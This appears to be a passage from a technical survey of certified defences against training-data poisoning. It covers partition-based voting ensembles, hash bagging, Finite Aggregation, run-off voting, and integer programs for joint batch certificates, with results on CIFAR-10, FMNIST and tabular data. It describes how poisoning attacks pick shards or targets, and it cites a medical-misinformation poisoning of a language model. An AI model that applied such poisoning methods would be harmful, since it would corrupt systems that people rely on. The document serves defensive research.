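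An attacker who can relabel 100 examples (η = 0.1%) can turn the copies of any one rare input into a 100–100 tie, which counts here as an error. If the attacker knows the target, the attack succeeds whenever the target is a rare input, which is 20% of the time. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy can still affect only one rare input, which causes errors on 0.2% of test points, or 2η. If there were 300 rare inputs and the common input were correspondingly less frequent, the targeted attack would succeed 60% of the time, but the loss in overall accuracy would still be 0.2%. A better learner could not prevent these errors, because a 100–100 tie looks the same whichever label is correct.

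Gao and colleagues prove a more extreme result for linear classifiers in three dimensions, with data on two parallel circles, one for each class. The attacker relabels the examples in a short arc around the target and in the matching arc on the other circle. Another linear classifier fits the altered data perfectly, so nothing in the data reveals the tampering. A PAC learner, which reaches any desired accuracy with high probability given enough clean data, has to fit the altered data as closely as it would fit clean data, and therefore mislabels the target. For any fixed share of poison, however small, this attack works on almost every target.

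Yet each of these attacks does little damage overall. With a budget of 3% of the training data, the two arcs cover 2% of the population, so one poisoned training set makes an accurate learner mislabel only about 2% of test points. The per-sample error, by contrast, is close to 100%.

This result is compatible with the bound of Hanneke and colleagues, which for d = 3 is a constant times 3η, because Gao and colleagues' impossibility result applies only to PAC learners. Hanneke and colleagues use a learner that gives up some accuracy on clean data in return for stability.

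Their learner is a voting ensemble much like DPA. For K replaced examples it uses about 7K shards, so the attacker can reach about one base model in seven. The error bound then follows roughly like this:

1. Each shard holds about n/(7K) = 1/(7η) examples. In the realizable case, a good base model's average error is proportional to d divided by the number of examples, and so to 7dη.
2. An attacker who controls a seventh of the votes can win on a test point only if at least 5/14 of the base models are already wrong there, since 1/7 + 5/14 = 1/2.
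3. The share of test points on which at least 5/14 of the base models are wrong cannot exceed 14/5 of their average error, which is again proportional to dη.

If η stays fixed, the shards stay the same size however much data arrives, so the base models stop improving. This is why the ensemble need not be a PAC learner. But Gao and colleagues prove that when the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the training set, for instance as the square root of n, a voting ensemble can bring the error as close to zero as desired and certify almost all of its predictions.

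Real data seldom allow a perfect classifier. Chornomaz and colleagues study this harder case, called agnostic learning, and compare the error under attack with that of the best classifier in the class on clean data. The smallest excess error that a learner can guarantee is √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, dη is 1% but √(dη) is 10%. Only a learner that makes random choices can achieve this rate, because an attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 1 on some populations.

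These theorems describe the best learner on the worst population, so they do not predict the gap for a particular image classifier. A large neural network can have a VC dimension above the number of training examples, so dη exceeds 1 with even one poisoned example. But the theorems do show that the ratio of the error from known targets to the error from an attack on everything has no fixed limit.

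### How much poison each goal has taken

Researchers have measured real attacks with different goals, but seldom on the same model. The most detailed recent evidence is for attacks on single targets. Xu and colleagues took 100 test images of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The attacker could make imperceptible changes to 500 training images (1% of the total), but could not change their labels. Across eight training runs for each of the 900 combinations of image and class, the attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. It succeeded in every run for 58.67% of the combinations, but in fewer than 40% of runs for 17.44%.

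Much of this variation was predictable without running an attack. Xu and colleagues trained clean models many times and recorded how consistently they labelled each test image correctly. For images with low consistency, the average attack success rate was 93.83%. For images that the clean models labelled with high confidence, it fell to 47.28% for some target classes. A DPA vote gap also measures how much independently trained models agree on an input, although DPA trains each model on different data.

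These attacks were far larger than any DPA can certify against. DPA counts each altered image as two changes, so altering 500 images uses a budget of 1,000, while no certificate from 50 shards can exceed 25. The experiments also used ordinary single networks. They show that attacks on one target often work at 1% poisoning, but they don't show the smallest amount of poison that would have worked.

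*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) comes closer to that minimum, but only for linear classifiers, by computing upper and lower bounds on the number of labels an attacker must change to alter one prediction. Gao and colleagues compared several kinds of model and found that those with higher ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable to attacks on a single target. They suggest that models that memorise their training data may be easier to mislead on a single input.

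Evidence on subgroups is more limited. Ooi cites Alber and colleagues, who replaced 0.001% of a language model's training tokens with medical misinformation and obtained a model prone to medical errors. This resembles an attack on a subgroup because the damage was aimed at one subject. Ooi also cites a finding that poisoning 5% of the training data can reduce a classifier's overall accuracy almost to that of random guessing.

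These figures come from different models and data, and from attackers with different powers, so they are weak evidence that ruining a whole model takes more poison than corrupting part of its behaviour. For example, the 0.001% for medical errors is a thousandth of the 1% that Xu and colleagues used against a single image, but this cannot mean that a whole subject is easier to corrupt than one prediction. When the model, the data and the attacker's powers are all the same, breaking every point in a set takes at least as much poison as breaking any one of them.

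## How is the worst attack on a whole batch computed?

In 2021, Schuchardt and colleagues published the first certificate that covers many predictions at once. It applies to graph neural networks when an attacker alters the test inputs. A year later, Chen and colleagues published such a certificate for voting ensembles under data poisoning. They record every base model's vote on every test point, then search for the attack that changes the most predictions. If no attack within the budget can change more than B of the N predictions, at least N − B stay the same.

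### The integer program

Chen and colleagues start with ordinary bagging, which they call vanilla bagging. Each of M base models trains on its own random subset of the n training examples, and the ensemble predicts the class with the most votes. One training example may appear in several subsets, unlike in DPA, where the shards don't overlap. As in DPA, an attacker who changes anything in a subset controls that base model's vote on every test point. Chen and colleagues state in their conference slides that the attacker also knows the whole test set in advance.

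The search takes the form of an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Here every variable is 0 or 1. Let z<sub>k</sub> be 1 if the attacker alters training example k, and let a<sub>j</sub> be 1 if at least one altered example is in the subset of base model j. The budget constraint is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k \le K.$$

This version covers only altered examples and counts each as one change. If the subsets are random, inserting or deleting an example could also affect which examples the other subsets contain.

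The program then counts votes. Let V<sub>i</sub>(c) be the number of votes for class c on test point x<sub>i</sub> before the attack, and let c<sub>i</sub> be the predicted class. The fewest votes that c<sub>i</sub> can have after the attack, and the most that a rival c can have, are

$$V_i^-(c_i) = V_i(c_i) - \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j\,\mathbf{1}[f_j(x_i) = c_i], \qquad V_i^+(c) = V_i(c) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j\,\mathbf{1}[f_j(x_i) \neq c].$$

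If every base model the attacker controls votes for a rival class c, the predicted class loses all the votes it had from those models, and c gains a vote from each one that had supported another class. These are the largest loss and gain the attacker can cause. The attacker can choose a different c for each test point.

The objective is the number of predictions that change:

$$\max_{z} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[V_i^-(c_i) < \max_{c \neq c_i}\big(V_i^+(c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c < c_i]\big)\Big].$$

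Votes are whole numbers, so the extra half matters only in a tie. Subtracting the maximum from N gives the number of predictions that provably stay the same, and this needs no true labels. To get certified accuracy, Chen and colleagues restrict the sum to the test points that the clean ensemble labels correctly. They subtract the resulting maximum from the number of those points and divide by N.

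Standard solvers require a linear objective and linear constraints, so the inner maximum and the indicator have to go. Let e<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the attack changes prediction i, and r<sub>ic</sub> be 1 if class c overtakes the predicted class on that point. Let g<sub>ic</sub> be the lead of the predicted class over c, plus 1 if the predicted class would win a tie. An equivalent linear program maximises the sum of the e<sub>i</sub> subject to the budget and

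$$a_j \le \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{subset } j} z_k, \qquad g_{ic}\, r_{ic} \le \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_{ijc}\, a_j, \qquad e_i \le \sum_{c \neq c_i} r_{ic}.$$

The weight w<sub>ijc</sub> is how much the attacker can close the gap between the predicted class and class c by controlling base model j. It is 2 if that model voted for the predicted class, 1 if it voted for a third class, and 0 if it already voted for c. In the earlier example with 31 votes for cat and 12 for dog, dog wins once the weights of the controlled models add up to 19, or to 20 if cat wins ties. In either case, controlling ten base models that voted for cat is enough and controlling nine is not, which agrees with the per-sample certificate of 9.

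The constraints for every test point use the same variables a<sub>j</sub>, so the attacker must choose one poisoned training set for the whole batch. If each point had its own copy of the a<sub>j</sub>, the program would give the per-sample count again.

### Hash bagging and a smaller search

Vanilla bagging is a weak defence because the attacker can pick the training examples that appear in the most subsets. Suppose 20 base models each train on a random 5% of a dataset with 35,211 examples. An average example appears in one subset, but about a dozen should appear in six or more. By poisoning two of these that share few subsets, the attacker can affect more than half of the base models, so no prediction can be certified.

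The remedy is to limit how many subsets any one example can enter. If no example enters more than Γ subsets, the attacker needs more than M/(2Γ) examples to reach over half of the base models. Chen and colleagues enforce this limit with hash bagging, which replaces the random draws with hash functions. When the subset sizes add up to the size of the training set, hash bagging is the same as DPA and needs only one hash function.

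If the defender wants more base models or larger subsets, a second hash function divides the whole training set again, and so on. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with six training examples and three base models that each need about three examples. The first hash function splits the six examples into two subsets, which train two of the models. The second splits them differently, and one of its subsets trains the third model.

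An inserted or deleted example now affects at most one subset in each partition, and an altered example affects at most two. The budget therefore applies to each partition separately:

$$\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{partition } l} a_j \le K \quad \text{for every partition } l, \qquad K = \text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + 2 \times \text{alterations}.$$

The program no longer contains the variables z<sub>k</sub>. In vanilla bagging, every training example has its own list of subsets, so the program has to search over which examples to alter. Under hash bagging, any two examples that land in the same subsets give the attacker the same control, so the program only has to search over which base models the attacker reaches. This reduces the number of combinations from 2<sup>n</sup> to 2<sup>M</sup>. For CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, it falls from 2<sup>50,000</sup> to 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>.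 With a budget of 10, the attacker can choose ten of the 50,000 training images in about 10<sup>40</sup> ways, but ten of the 50 shards in only about 10 billion ways.

The smaller program loses no accuracy, because an attacker can reach any chosen subset in each partition by inserting an example whose hash values assign it to those subsets. With two partitions of 20 subsets each, about 1 in 400 random variants of an image will land in any chosen pair of subsets, so a suitable one is easy to find.

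The program can also leave out every test point whose vote gap is too wide for the budget. Only the breakable points remain.

Chen and colleagues found that hash bagging has about the same ordinary accuracy as vanilla bagging. In their tests on two image datasets, it certified the most predictions when the subsets formed exactly one partition. With less than one full partition, there are too few votes or the base models are too weak, and with more than one, each inserted example starts to reach more than one base model.

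### Why the problem is hard

A reduction from a well-known hard problem proves that both programs are NP-hard. A fast method for every case of an NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Chen and colleagues argue for NP-hardness by rewriting their program as a binary integer program, a type of problem known to be hard in general. That argument is incomplete, because many easy problems can be written as integer programs too.

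Suppose there are two classes, a budget of K and M = 2K + 3 shards, and on every test point exactly two base models vote for the wrong class. With K = 2, there are seven shards and every vote is 5 to 2 for the correct class. The attacker can break a point only by using the whole budget on shards whose models vote correctly there, which changes the vote to 3 to 4. If the model from one of the two poisoned shards was already voting wrongly, the vote is 4 to 3 and the point survives. For any K, a point breaks exactly when both models that vote wrongly on it come from the K + 3 shards that the attacker leaves alone.

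The shards can be pictured as people, and each test point as a friendship between the two shards that vote wrongly on it. The attacker wants to leave alone the group of K + 3 people with the most friendships within it. Anyone who could always find this group could also tell whether a network contains K + 3 people who are all friends with one another. This is the clique problem, which is NP-hard even when the group makes up about half of the network, as it does here.

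Hardness describes how the work grows in the worst case, so small instances may still be easy. With 50 shards, there are only 50 attacks to try at K = 1, but 2.1 million at K = 5, 10 billion at K = 10 and 47 trillion at K = 20. Each attack has to be checked against every breakable point.

### A valid bound from an unfinished search

Chen and colleagues give their programs to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Such solvers avoid trying every attack by first solving an easier problem, in which the attacker may poison a fraction of a shard. This relaxed problem also allows every real attack, so its maximum is at least as large as the true one. The solver then splits the problem into branches, for instance one where the attacker poisons shard 1 and one where the attacker does not, and solves the relaxed problem in each. It can drop a branch if the relaxed maximum there is no better than the best real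 attack found so far.

In the five-shard example with K = 2, a point breaks if the attacker controls at least one of the three shards that vote correctly on it.

1. In the relaxed problem, the attacker puts 0.4 of a poisoned example into each of the five shards. Every point loses 1.2 correct votes, so all ten count as broken. The bound is 10.
2. If the attacker must poison shard 1, six points break at once. The remaining example, even when spread over the other shards, adds at most 3. The bound for this branch is 9.
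3. If the attacker must not poison shard 1, the bound is still 10, so the solver branches again on shard 2. Both of the new branches have a bound of 9.
4. Poisoning shards 1 and 2 really does break nine points. The maximum is therefore 9, and one point of the ten has survived.

If the solver stopped after the first step, it would report that at most ten points can break, and the certificate would cover no points instead of one. This result is weaker than the exact answer but still valid. Throughout the search, the solver tracks the damage done by the best attack found so far and an upper bound on the damage of any attack. Gurobi's documentation page *MIP Logging* states that the true optimum always lies between these two numbers.

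A certificate has to use the upper bound on the damage. Subtracting the damage of the best attack found so far would give a higher certified figure, but that figure would be wrong if a better attack exists. Since the program contains only breakable points, the upper bound is at worst the number of those points, which gives the same result as counting per-sample certificates. Stopping early can therefore lose the benefit of joint certification, but it cannot make the result worse than the per-sample count.

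### Splitting the test set into groups

A cheaper method is to divide the test set into groups, find the worst attack on each group with the full budget K, and add up the results. If the groups are T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

$$\max_{D'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i(D') \;\le\; \sum_{g} \, \max_{D'} \sum_{i \in T_g} e_i(D').$$

On the right-hand side, the attacker can choose a separate poisoned training set for each group, so the result may overstate the damage but cannot understate it. The result equals the per-sample count when each group has one point, and the exact batch figure when there is a single group. For a fixed group size, the total time grows linearly with the number of test points instead of exponentially.

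The gap between the bound and the exact answer depends on which points share a group. The table shows two ways to group the ten points of the five-shard example at K = 1, where the exact answer is four surviving points.

| First group | Second group | Most errors in the first group | Most errors in the second group | Points proved to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123, 124, 125, 134, 135 | 145, 234, 235, 245, 345 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
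| 123, 234, 345, 145, 125 | 124, 134, 135, 235, 245 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In the first split, shard 1 votes correctly on every point in the first group, so one poisoned example breaks all five. In the second group, the attacker does best by poisoning shard 4 or shard 5, either of which breaks four points. The two groups add up to nine errors, which leaves one certified point.

The second split spreads the dependence on each shard evenly between the groups. Every shard votes correctly on exactly three points in each group, so the attacker can break three in one group and three in the other. The sum is six, the same as for the whole batch, so splitting does not loosen the bound. The attacker gains nothing by choosing a different shard for each group, because any single shard is a best choice for both.

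The predictions in a good group therefore depend on the shards in much the same way as those in the whole batch. Grouping similar images would probably be a mistake, since their votes tend to depend on the same base models. Every split gives a valid bound, so a defender can try several and keep the highest certified count.

### Results on two-class data

Chen and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, each with 10,000 test points. Two of them, Bank and Electricity, are tabular datasets with two classes. Bank has 35,211 training records from a marketing campaign, and Electricity has 35,312 for predicting whether a price goes up or down. The base models were simple Bayes classifiers on one and support vector machines on the other, but the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about which was which.

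On these two datasets, the solver found the exact worst attack in less than 100 seconds. With 20 base models, the attacker can choose from only about a million sets of models to control. The figures below are for hash bagging with 20 base models. They are the numbers of test points, out of 10,000, that are guaranteed to stay correctly labelled. Without poison, the ensembles label 8,020 points correctly on Bank and 7,739 on Electricity.

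| Budget K | Bank, per sample | Bank, jointly | Electricity, per sample | Electricity, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,788 | 7,831 | 7,681 | 7,701 |
| 2 | 7,403 | 7,464 | 7,621 | 7,663 |
| 5 | 3,817 | 3,881 | 7,362 | 7,458 |
| 7 | 2,283 | 2,349 | 7,157 | 7,265 |
| 10 | 284 | 284 | 2,198 | 2,200 |

Joint certification never gains much more than one percentage point here. Chen and colleagues emphasise the reduction in the number of predictions that the attacker can spoil, which makes the effect look larger. On Electricity at K = 1, that reduction is 34.5%, or 20 test points, because the attacker could spoil only 58 correct predictions to begin with.

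The choice of measure also affects how the gap seems to change with the budget. On Bank, the reduction falls from 18.5% at K = 1 to 1.15% at K = 7, while the number of extra certified points rises slightly, from 43 to 66. The percentage falls because the number of breakable correct predictions grows from 232 to 5,737. On Electricity, the number of extra certified points grows from 20 to 108 over the same range, while the percentage falls from 34.5% to 18.6%. The number of extra points also drops almost to zero only at K = 10, when the attacker can reach half of the base models.

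Doubling the number of base models from 20 to 40, while keeping each subset at 5% of the training data, changed little. One inserted example then reaches two of 40 base models instead of one of 20, which is the same share of the vote.

The choice between vanilla and hash bagging mattered much more than the choice of certificate. On Bank with 20 base models, the joint certified accuracy at K = 1 was 35.88% for vanilla bagging and 78.31% for hash bagging. At K = 2, it was zero for vanilla bagging and 74.64% for hash bagging.

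### Results on images

The other two datasets are CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST), which has 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes. The base models were convolutional networks that used the Network in Network design. The solver could not finish on these datasets, so Chen and colleagues set a total time limit of two seconds per breakable test point. On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards and K = 10, there were 4,680 such points, so the limit for the whole batch was about 2.6 hours.

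They also ran the calculation with the test set split into groups, again at two seconds per point. The table gives the results for 50 shards, where hash bagging is the same as DPA. Each entry is the number of test images, out of 10,000, that provably stay correctly labelled.

| Dataset | Budget K | Per sample | Jointly, one group | Jointly, split into groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5,864 | 5,985 | 6,147 |
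| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4,705 | 4,848 | 5,113 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 3,339 | 3,434 | 3,733 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 1,961 | 2,007 | 2,234 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| FMNIST | 5 | 8,635 | 8,719 | 8,716 |
| FMNIST | 10 | 8,246 | 8,327 | 8,385 |
| FMNIST | 15 | 7,700 | 7,780 | 7,892 |
| FMNIST | 20 | 6,943 | 7,020 | 7,150 |
| FMNIST | 25 | 308 | 327 | 308 |

On CIFAR-10 at K = 10, the per-sample certified accuracy is 47.05%. The joint calculation raises it to 48.48% when the solver runs on the whole batch and to 51.13% when the batch is split into groups. The clean ensemble labels 6,996 images correctly, and the per-sample certificates don't rule out an attack that makes it mislabel up to 2,291 of them. Splitting the batch into groups lowers that bound by 17.8%, to 1,883. The reduction is 25.0% at K = 5, 10.8% at K = 15 and 5.42% at K = 20.

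Some of this decline is real, because a larger budget gives the attacker more combinations of shards to choose from. But the problem also becomes harder to solve as the budget grows, and a solver that runs out of time returns a looser bound. The image results don't show how much each effect contributes. The Bank and Electricity results are better evidence that the relative gap shrinks, because every figure there is exact.

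Chen and colleagues also applied the certificate of Jia and colleagues to vanilla bagging, and they rank it below both of their own. That ranking holds at the smallest budget they tested. But on CIFAR-10 with 50 base models and K = 5, their figures show that Jia and colleagues' method certifies 1,501 correct predictions, while the other two certify none. This is because the integer program assumes an attacker who can see which training images ended up in which subsets and can choose the images that appear most often. Jia and colleagues instead certify the average vote over all possible random subsets, so no image has an unusually large influence.

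### Why splitting beat the single run

With unlimited time, splitting the batch could never give a tighter bound than a single run over the whole batch, because splitting gives the attacker extra freedom. In practice, the solver stays far from the optimum when it handles thousands of test points at once. It gets much closer on a group of 75 points, even with only 150 seconds. On CIFAR-10, the unfinished search loosened the bound more than splitting did.

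Running the solver for longer would be an inefficient way to close the difference. When Chen and colleagues did this on the unsplit CIFAR-10 problem, the number of certified predictions grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the running time, so each doubling of the time added about the same small number of certified predictions.

The results for 100 shards support this explanation. At K = 20 on CIFAR-10, the single run certified only 22 more correct predictions than the per-sample count, while splitting certified 330 more. Splitting could not have certified that many more if the attacker could break nearly all of the breakable points. On FMNIST with 50 shards and K = 5, only 331 correct predictions were breakable, and the single run did slightly better than splitting.

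The best group size also depends on the budget. Chen and colleagues measured the share of breakable predictions that survive in random groups of different sizes, with the same limit of two seconds per point. The averages for CIFAR-10 with 50 shards were as follows.

| Group size | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.33% | 7.67% | 1.33% | 0% |
| 75 | 11.56% | 10.67% | 2.89% | 0% |
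| 125 | 9.33% | 8.00% | 5.07% | 0.80% |
| 200 | 8.33% | 5.83% | 4.25% | 2.00% |

At K = 20, an attacker can find 20 shards that break every point in a group of 50 or 75, so small groups don't improve on the per-sample count. Larger groups contain more conflicts over which shards to poison. At K = 5, small groups already contain enough conflicts, and larger ones mainly slow the solver down. When Chen and colleagues let the solver finish every group, larger groups certified more.

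Certified accuracy also rose with group size in later work by Ooi, which used a more general program, a newer version of Gurobi and more time per group. For DPA with 50 shards on CIFAR-10 at K = 10, it was 46.30% for groups of one, 50.50% for groups of 100 and 54.34% for groups of 400. The 51.13% that Chen and colleagues obtained is therefore probably well below what an exact calculation for the whole batch would give.

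### What "tight" means here

Chen and colleagues describe their certificates as tight, which here means that nobody can prove a higher number of survivors knowing only which training examples are in which subset and how each base model votes.

This claim applies to the exact solution of the program. The results on Bank and Electricity are tight in this sense. The results on CIFAR-10 and FMNIST are valid lower bounds but may not be tight, because the solver did not finish the single run and splitting allows a different attack on each group. A better solver could raise these bounds without changing the model or the threat model.

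Even an exact solution is tight only if one poisoned example gives the attacker control of a base model's votes. Suppose each base model in the five-shard example could withstand any one poisoned example. An attacker with K = 1 could then change nothing, and all ten points would survive. The program would still report that six can break, because it doesn't account for how the base models respond to poison. The resulting bound of four survivors would be valid but far too low.

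Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that knowledge of the model architecture could improve the certificate. For example, Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute a separate label-flip count for each base model and each class it could switch to. The number of flips needed then varies from vote to vote, so a certificate that was tight when changing any vote took one flip may no longer be tight.

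## Can the calculation handle better voting rules and models that resist some poison?

Chen and colleagues built their joint calculation for a plain majority vote and assumed that an attacker can take over a base model with a single poisoned example. For single predictions, other researchers have improved on both points by changing how the training data reach the base models or how the ensemble counts votes, and by measuring how much poison a base model withstands. Ooi tried to combine these improvements in one joint program.

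### Overlapping shards

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, extended DPA by using each training example in several base models. In Finite Aggregation, a hash function splits the training data into Md small buckets, where d is a whole number that the defender chooses. Each bucket goes to d of the Md base models, and each base model receives d buckets. A base model therefore trains on about 1/M of the data, as in DPA, but training the whole ensemble takes d times as much computation. With d = 1, the method is DPA.

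One poisoned example now reaches d of the Md models, the same share of the vote as before. The defender gains because those d models seldom all vote for the predicted class. Suppose a DPA ensemble of six models gives three votes to cat and one each to dog, deer and bird. One poisoned example can move a vote from cat to dog, tying them 2–2. With d = 2, there are twelve models and the votes become 6, 2, 2 and 2. If every bucket feeds two models that disagree, one poisoned example can take at most one vote from cat and give at most two to dog, so cat still leads 5 to 4.

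The certificate uses the weights from the joint program of Chen and colleagues, written here as w<sub>jc′</sub> for model j and rival class c′: 2 for a vote for the predicted class c, 1 for a third class and 0 for c′ itself. The power of a bucket b is the total weight of the models it feeds:

$$p_b(c') = \sum_{j \text{ fed by } b} w_{jc'}.$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the prediction survives K insertions or deletions if, for every rival c′, the K largest values of p<sub>b</sub>(c′) add up to no more than

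$$n_c - n_{c'} - \mathbf{1}[c' < c].$$

Ooi points out that the result can be too pessimistic. If a model is trained on two poisoned buckets, the sum counts its vote twice, although the attacker can change that vote only once.

On CIFAR-10 with M = 50 and K = 10, per-sample certified accuracy rose from 46.44% for DPA to 48.85% with d = 16 and 50.31% with d = 32. The benefit shrinks at large budgets, and at K = 20 even d = 32 added only 0.57 percentage points.

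The same paper contains an early batch certificate. Let O<sub>i</sub>(Q) be 1 if the ensemble labels x<sub>i</sub> correctly and provably continues to do so under any attack within the budget that touches only the buckets in Q. The certified accuracy of the test set is then

$$\min_{|Q| \le K} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} O_i(Q).$$

The minimum is outside the sum, so the attacker has to poison the same buckets for every test point. Wang and colleagues call this formula computationally inefficient. They used it only at K = 1, where trying each bucket in turn is enough, to measure how far the per-sample count falls short. For DPA with 50 shards on CIFAR-10, the per-sample figure was 67.85% and the batch figure was 68.79%. The clean ensemble labelled 70.15% of the images correctly, so 230 correct predictions were individually breakable, but 94 of them (41%) survived the worst single poisoned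 example. On MNIST with 1,200 shards, the two figures were the same because one vote in 1,200 rarely changes a prediction.

### A run-off between the top two classes

A plain vote ignores how a model that voted for fox scored cat and dog. Rezaei and colleagues use this information in Run-Off Election. Each base model scores every class and first votes for the one with the highest score. The two classes with the most votes advance to a second round, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher. The method needs no extra training.

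Suppose ten base models give 5 votes to cat, 3 to dog and 2 to fox, and ties go to cat first and then to dog. A plain vote has a certificate of 1, because moving two votes from cat to dog changes the result. If both fox models prefer cat to dog, cat wins the run-off by 7 to 3, and an attacker must poison three shards to reverse that result.

But an attacker can also interfere in the first round, so the certificate has to cover two kinds of attack. Let g(c, c′) be the lead of class c over class c′, plus 1 if c would win a tie. With disjoint shards, an attacker must poison at least ⌈g(c, c′)/2⌉ shards for c′ to overtake c. The brackets mean rounding up, and negative values count as zero.

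1. **The predicted class loses in the first round.** Two rivals must both overtake it. A vote that moves from the predicted class to one rival closes that rival's gap by 2 and the other's by 1. If the gaps are p and q, the number of poisoned shards T(p, q) follows from

$$T(p,q) = 1 + \min\{T(p-1,\,q-2),\; T(p-2,\,q-1)\},$$

with T(p, q) = ⌈max(p, q)/2⌉ once either gap is 1 or less. The attacker picks the pair of rivals with the lowest T.

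2. **The predicted class loses in the run-off.** Some class must reach the second round by overtaking the runner-up, unless it is the runner-up, and then beat the predicted class head to head. The attacker needs at least the larger of the two numbers of poisoned shards that these steps require.

The certificate is one less than the number of poisoned shards needed for the easier of the two routes. In the example, the first-round gaps are 3 for dog and 4 for fox, and T(3, 4) = 3. If the three dog models also rank cat above fox, neither rival can win the run-off with fewer than three poisoned shards, so the certificate is 2 instead of 1.

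The second route sometimes makes the certificate too low. If the three dog models prefer fox to cat, a run-off between cat and fox is tied 5 to 5. Fox needs one poisoned shard to displace dog and one to beat cat. Rezaei and colleagues' formula takes the larger of these numbers, which is 1, and gives a certificate of 0, but the true value is 1. No single shard can do both, because the only vote that lets fox pass dog comes from a dog model, which already prefers fox to cat.

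On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards and K = 10, the run-off raised DPA's per-sample certified accuracy from 46.44% to 49.09%. Rezaei and colleagues also tested a variant, suggested by an anonymous reviewer, that trains d models on each shard with different random seeds and averages their scores before voting. With d = 16 and the run-off, this variant reached 52.71%.

With d = 32 they report 61.51%, and an even larger advantage at K = 20, which is the paper's headline improvement of 27 percentage points. The d = 32 result looks doubtful because going from 16 to 32 models changed their other figures by less than one point, and when Ooi ran the same configuration, the per-sample figure at K = 10 was 52.95%.

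### Ooi's program

Ooi describes the attack with one whole number for each shard: a<sub>j</sub> is the number of poisoned examples the attacker puts into shard j. Each test point x<sub>i</sub> has a margin G<sub>i</sub>, the number of votes that can flip without changing the correct prediction. For a plain vote or a run-off, G<sub>i</sub> is the per-sample certificate. If the clean ensemble is already wrong, G<sub>i</sub> is −1. Finally, R<sub>ij</sub> is the intrinsic robustness of base model j on x<sub>i</sub>, meaning the number of poisoned examples it provably withstands before its vote there can change. The worst-case batch error is

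$$\max_{a} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,G_i < \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[a_j > R_{ij}]\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j = K.$$

The inner sum counts flipped votes, and a prediction fails when that count exceeds its margin. Yes-or-no variables for the two conditions turn the formula into a mixed-integer program that a standard solver accepts. A new voting rule only requires a new way to calculate G<sub>i</sub>, and any proof about a single model can supply R<sub>ij</sub>.

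### What the printed formula computes

In all the image experiments, Ooi sets every R<sub>ij</sub> to 0. Every poisoned shard then counts as a flipped vote on every test point, so the inner sum equals the number of poisoned shards for all points. The attacker does best by poisoning K different shards, and a prediction fails whenever G<sub>i</sub> is less than K, which is exactly when it lacks a per-sample certificate of size K. The printed program therefore returns the per-sample count for any batch size.

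The five-shard example confirms this. Every margin is 0, so with K = 1 the program counts all ten points as broken, although the worst real attack breaks only six. The program also gives 0% for Ooi's own example with three models and three images, where the correct answer is 33%.

This answer is valid but gains nothing. To improve on it, the program must account for which class each shard votes for. One repair is to count only the poisoned shards that vote for the predicted class. The printed program can do this if R<sub>ij</sub> is set very high for every shard that votes for another class. With two classes, the repair gives the exact answer.

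With three or more classes it is unsafe, because an attacker can also move votes from a third class to a rival. In the earlier example, with 5 votes for cat, 3 for dog and 2 for fox, and a plain vote in which cat wins ties, the margin is 1. The repaired program therefore counts the prediction as broken only if the attacker poisons two cat shards. But an attacker who poisons one cat shard and one fox shard can move both votes to dog, which then wins 5 to 4. Of the 45 possible pairs of shards, 20 break the prediction, and the repaired program finds only ten of them.

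The error can be larger with 50 shards. Suppose cat has 22 votes, dog has 12 and several other classes share 16. The margin is 5, so the repaired program requires six poisoned cat shards before it counts the prediction as changed. But an attacker with K = 10 who poisons four cat shards, three dog shards and three of the others can raise dog to 19 votes and lower cat to 18. A program that misses such attacks reports too many surviving predictions, so its output is not a valid certificate.

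The printed formula for Finite Aggregation has a separate error: its budget constraint sums poison over models when it should sum over buckets. The poison reaching model j is the total over all buckets that feed it, and the constraint requires these totals to add up to K. Each poisoned example is counted in d of the totals, so they add up to d times the number of poisoned examples. With d = 16, no whole number of poisoned examples gives a sum of 10, or any other budget that Ooi tested with this method. Ooi's code presumably sums over buckets, since the reported certified accuracy is much lower than the clean level of about 70%, where it would have stayed if the attacker couldn't poison anything.

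### A sound version

A sound program has to keep track of rivals separately, as that of Chen and colleagues does. As there, w<sub>ijc</sub> is the weight of model j for rival c, g<sub>ic</sub> is the lead that c has to close, and r<sub>ic</sub> and e<sub>i</sub> record whether c overtakes the predicted class c<sub>i</sub> and whether the prediction fails. The new variable b<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the attacker controls the vote of model j on x<sub>i</sub>. The program maximises the sum of the e<sub>i</sub> over the correctly labelled points, subject to

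$$\sum_{j} a_j \le K, \qquad (R_{ij}+1)\,b_{ij} \le a_j, \qquad g_{ic}\,r_{ic} \le \sum_j w_{ijc}\,b_{ij}, \qquad e_i \le \sum_{c \ne c_i} r_{ic}.$$

When every R<sub>ij</sub> is 0, this is Chen and colleagues' program for DPA. Intrinsic robustness affects only the second constraint, which requires more than R<sub>ij</sub> poisoned examples in shard j before the attacker controls that vote.

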